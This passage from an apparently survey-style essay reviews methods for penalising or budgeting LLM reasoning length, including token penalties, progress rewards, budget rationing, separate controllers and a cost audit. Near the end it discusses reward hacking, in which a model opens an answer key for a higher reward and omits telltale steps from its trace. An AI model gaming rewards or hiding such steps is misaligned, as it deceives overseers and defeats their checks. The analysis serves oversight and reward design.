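Developers more often add a penalty for thinking to an ordinary outcome-based reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which a small Llama model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, its average response to school maths problems fell from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent.

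The training worked as designed. Accuracy fell from 0.539 to 0.356, but the average token penalty fell further, from 0.392 to 0.147, so the average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.209. At 0.005 per token, the penalty for 1,000 tokens cancels the reward for five correct answers, so giving up accuracy was the right trade under that reward. Whoever picked 0.005 had decided how many tokens a correct answer was worth, probably without thinking of it in those terms.

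Penalizing longer reasoning also has different effects on different questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often three small Qwen3 models solved them. Accuracy depended on reasoning length mainly for questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Even on those questions, the longest traces were less accurate than those of typical length. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is confused about a question.

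Several methods therefore avoid charging for every token:

- In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), the penalty starts only once the model's accuracy on a question passes a threshold, and then grows with accuracy.
- *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a bonus for brevity that shrinks as answers get longer. Cutting 100 tokens from a short answer therefore gains more than cutting 100 from a long one.
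- *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalises a trace only if it is longer than the median correct trace for the same question. Most of the penalty goes to steps that did little to raise the probability of the answer.

The stepwise penalty could fall mostly on steps that help only later, such as the first reveal in the example with two hidden parts.

### Rewarding progress and rationing a budget

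Another way to discourage waste is to reward a model for getting closer to the answer as it reasons. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide a trace into blocks, such as separate attempts at a problem. After each block, they interrupt the model, make it answer, and give the block a bonus equal to the change in the chance of a correct answer. Because the model has to answer immediately, this bonus is closer to the value of computation than a rerun estimate is.

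They judge a whole trace by its cumulative regret, which adds up how far the model's chance of success falls below the best achievable chance after each block. Suppose the best achievable chance is 0.8 throughout. A trace whose chances after four blocks are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 has a regret of 0.6, while one with 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 has a regret of 1.8. An ordinary outcome reward doesn't distinguish between the two traces, because both end with a chance of 0.8.

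On competition mathematics, small models trained with the bonus used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently as models trained on outcomes alone, and their accuracy improved two to three times as much over the original models. Qu and colleagues warn that simply rewarding success in the fewest tokens can teach a model to commit to an answer too early.

A fixed token budget is an alternative to a stated penalty for using tokens. In the exam study described earlier, models mostly worked from top to bottom and rationed their tokens badly. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to ration them better. The model receives three maths problems, which it must take in order, and a shared budget of 1,024 tokens. Before each problem, it either decides to skip it or predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more.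 It learns first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, where it earns a point only if both the answer and the predicted token range are correct.

With 512 tokens and the harder problems placed first, the original model averaged 0.15 correct answers out of three, and the trained model averaged 0.93. With 1,024 tokens, training raised the average from 0.49 to 1.12. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on predicting how much computation a problem will take. A version trained the same way but rewarded only for correct answers averaged 1.19 with 1,024 tokens, slightly more than the full method. The predictions helped at 512 tokens, a budget the model hadn't trained on, where the simpler version averaged 0.68 and the full method 0.93.

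The reward for accurate predictions can also encourage padding. A model that predicts it will use 256 to 512 tokens and finds the answer in 200 earns nothing, though it would have earned a point by adding 56 tokens of filler. The shared budget discourages padding only when later problems need the tokens. Under a budget, a token's value is the reward it could have earned on those problems, so people have to choose only the budget, not a value for each token.

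### Separate controllers

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a second, smaller model to supervise the reasoning model instead of retraining the reasoning model itself. At paragraph breaks, this controller reads the trace and lets the reasoning model continue, asks it to be concise, tells it to skip to the shortest remaining derivation, or tells it to finish. Training compares eight attempts at each problem. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1, and a correct one gets 1 plus a bonus that ranges from 0 for the longest correct attempt to 0.5 for the shortest.

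The penalty per token in this reward varies. If two correct attempts take 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the shorter one gets an extra 0.5, the same as if the longer one had taken 11,000.

The controller still has an incentive to stop early even if only correct answers get the bonus. Suppose it can allow a long trace that earns no bonus or cut the trace short and earn the full bonus if the answer is correct. If the long trace is right with probability p and the short one with probability q, their expected rewards are 2p − 1 and 2.5q − 1. Stopping early therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever q is more than 80 per cent of p, for example when accuracy falls from 80 to 65 per cent.

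In the experiments, accuracy mostly didn't fall. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the controller cut tokens by 47.3 per cent on average over four benchmarks and raised accuracy from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent. It also worked with models it hadn't trained on, such as Qwen3-14B, where it cut tokens by 53.7 per cent and raised accuracy from 71.0 to 74.1 per cent. The controller learned to interfere less, and on the hardest MATH problems it let the reasoner continue 77.2 per cent of the time, up from 0.6 per cent before training. General-purpose models without this training did worse as controllers. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH problems was 76.4 per cent, compared with 88.0 per cent with the trained controller and 85.2 per cent with no controller.

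Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the bonus. When Wen and colleagues doubled it, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 82.0 per cent on MATH problems and from 74.7 to 59.0 per cent on problems from the AMC, another American school competition. The smaller bonus was the only setting they tried that improved accuracy on all five benchmarks in that comparison, so a developer who used the method with a different bonus could get a much worse model.

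*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate controller the job of choosing what to do next in long agent tasks. The controller reviews the work so far, proposes options, weighs them against the remaining budget, and instructs worker models. It follows prompts and has no special training. The researchers compared it with an agent that makes each decision in a single call, and counted the controller's calls against the same budget as the workers'.

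With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,200 calls, the controller's agent passed 71.5 per cent of the tests on a program-rebuilding benchmark, compared with 63.7 per cent for the simpler agent and 58.0 for OpenAI's Codex. But the simpler agent stopped after about 18 per cent of its calls, while agents with the controller used roughly 89 to 101 per cent of theirs. Each additional percentage point therefore took about 110 to 130 more calls, and whether that is worthwhile again depends on the price. At a limit of 400 calls, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse with the controller, scoring 56.6 per cent with it and 62.7 without.

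Scoville, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use prompts instead of a reward in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each round, a language model estimates what kinds of reasoning a problem still requires. They report 9 per cent higher accuracy than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but each round requires several model calls besides the one that works on the problem.

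### Counting every cost

A controller reduces total computation only if it uses less than it saves. Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* by stopping models every 256 tokens as they solved maths problems and comparing an immediate answer with four separate 256-token continuations from the same point. Because the preceding text is identical, the comparison avoids the problem that models write longer traces when confused.

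| Model | Wrong answers that a continuation corrected | Right answers that a continuation spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% |

These rates imply that more thinking can reduce accuracy, which makes it harmful even if the computation it uses is ignored. If Qwen3's current answer has a probability e of being wrong, continuing changes the chance of a right answer by 0.266e − 0.014(1 − e), which is negative when e is below 5 per cent. For the DeepSeek model, the threshold is about 9 per cent. The calculation assumes that the average rates apply to every problem, which is only roughly true. For example, right answers that had stayed the same over several checkpoints were less likely to become wrong.

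Chu and colleagues then had simple controllers distribute a shared budget over many problems, and mainly measured average accuracy as the budget ran down. Giving each problem another 256 tokens in turn scored 0.851 with Qwen3 and 0.813 with DeepSeek. A controller that favoured problems where the current answer was probably wrong raised these scores by 1.8 and 1.6 per cent. Controllers that also predicted whether more thinking would correct the error added almost nothing; the largest further gain was 0.7 per cent, with DeepSeek. Researchers who tried to predict the benefit of tool calls had the same difficulty.

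Some signals took more computation to produce than they saved. One controller solved each problem four times in parallel and used the agreement between the answers to decide where to continue. With DeepSeek, it scored 0.819 when the researchers ignored the computation used by the three extra solutions. When they counted it, the score was 0.672, far below that of simply taking turns. Controllers that consulted a process reward model did 25 to 48 per cent worse than taking turns.

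Looking only one step ahead also lowered scores. On small groups of problems with Qwen3, Chu and colleagues gave one controller the true benefit of every next step, and it scored 0.820. A second controller, given the best plan over many steps, scored 0.902. Better estimates of each step's immediate benefit therefore wouldn't be enough to close the gap.

The audit tested three open models on mathematics alone, with controllers much simpler than MetaCtrl. It doesn't contradict the savings that Wen and colleagues report, which have some independent support. Wen and colleagues counted the tokens the controller writes but not those it reads. With the controller and Qwen3-8B sharing one chip, they also measured an average of 16.0 seconds per MATH problem, down from 31.6. A busy server handles many requests at once, so the saving in total computation could be smaller than the saving in time.

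De Sabbata and colleagues' models don't run a separate controller when they answer, but training them took computation. The five rounds of training required about 57,000 traces, or some 11 million tokens at 200 tokens each. After training, the larger model wrote 107 fewer tokens per question than it did with worked examples in its prompt, so it would have to answer about 107,000 questions to offset the traces alone. A popular product would answer that many quickly, but a small research project might not.

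### What a charge for thinking misses

All of these trained systems learned from questions with known answers. De Sabbata and colleagues point out that their reward doesn't strictly require an automatic check, because it uses the probability of a reference answer. But a condolence letter can take many good forms, and rewarding the model for making one reference letter more likely would penalise reasoning that led to a better one.

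A model can also stop too early when the estimate of its progress is wrong. MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* describes a system that gives less computation to a problem when a process reward model rates the partial solutions as promising. The system used as little as half the computation of earlier methods at similar accuracy. But existing process reward models often overestimated the chance of success, so the researchers first had to correct these estimates to keep the system from cutting computation too far.

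Penalizing a model for each token it writes may remove reasoning that people need. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a user wants to search for. Under a constant length penalty, the model eventually lost its visible reasoning faster than it learned to base its predictions on the user's information. According to the report, a short trace may mean either that the request was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query.

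A shorter trace can be harder to supervise even when accuracy doesn't drop. A sentence such as "the answer key is in this folder, so I'll open it" uses a few tokens and doesn't change the result. A length penalty therefore rewards leaving it out, and a person checking for unacceptable steps loses the evidence.

The reward also favours the unacceptable step. Suppose it deducts 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. Solving a problem honestly takes 4,000 tokens and succeeds 85 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81. Opening the answer key takes 100 tokens and always succeeds, for a reward of 0.999. A larger deduction would increase cheating's advantage. A developer could add a penalty for opening the key, but first somebody has to decide that opening it is wrong and find a way to detect it.

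### The judgments left to people

Someone still has to set the price, which is easier to judge in money than in fractions of a correct answer. If 1,000 tokens cost one cent, the 2,000 tokens in the opening example cost two cents and gain 0.05 of a correct answer, so they are worth using if a correct answer is worth more than 40 cents. A correct answer to a trivia question may not be worth that much, but the correct dose of a medicine certainly is, so a single price will be wrong for many questions. An effort setting can let the user adjust the price.

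The price also depends on whose costs count. At 50 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds. If the user sits idle and their time is worth the average US wage, the wait costs them about 37 cents, and a correct answer must now be worth nearly 8 dollars to justify the extra reasoning. A company that pays only for the tokens would use too much reasoning for this user, and one that charges a flat monthly fee might use too little for someone who is happy to wait. Publishing the price would let users object to it, which they can't do when it is hidden in a training setting such as γ.

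People also have to grade results that no program can check, such as advice or a research plan. They can do this without knowing which steps produced the result. But graders who like answers that look thorough will partly cancel the penalty for thinking, so a developer needs to correct their ratings for length before setting the size of the penalty.

People also have to set the rules on what the model may compute. A rule such as "Don't open files that contain the answers" can apply before the model acts, and a program or a person can check the log for violations without estimating how useful the file was. Using a fixed penalty for violations would be risky, because a model would break the rule whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. Blocking access to the file avoids this, and so does giving no reward to any attempt that breaks the rule, provided the check catches the violation.
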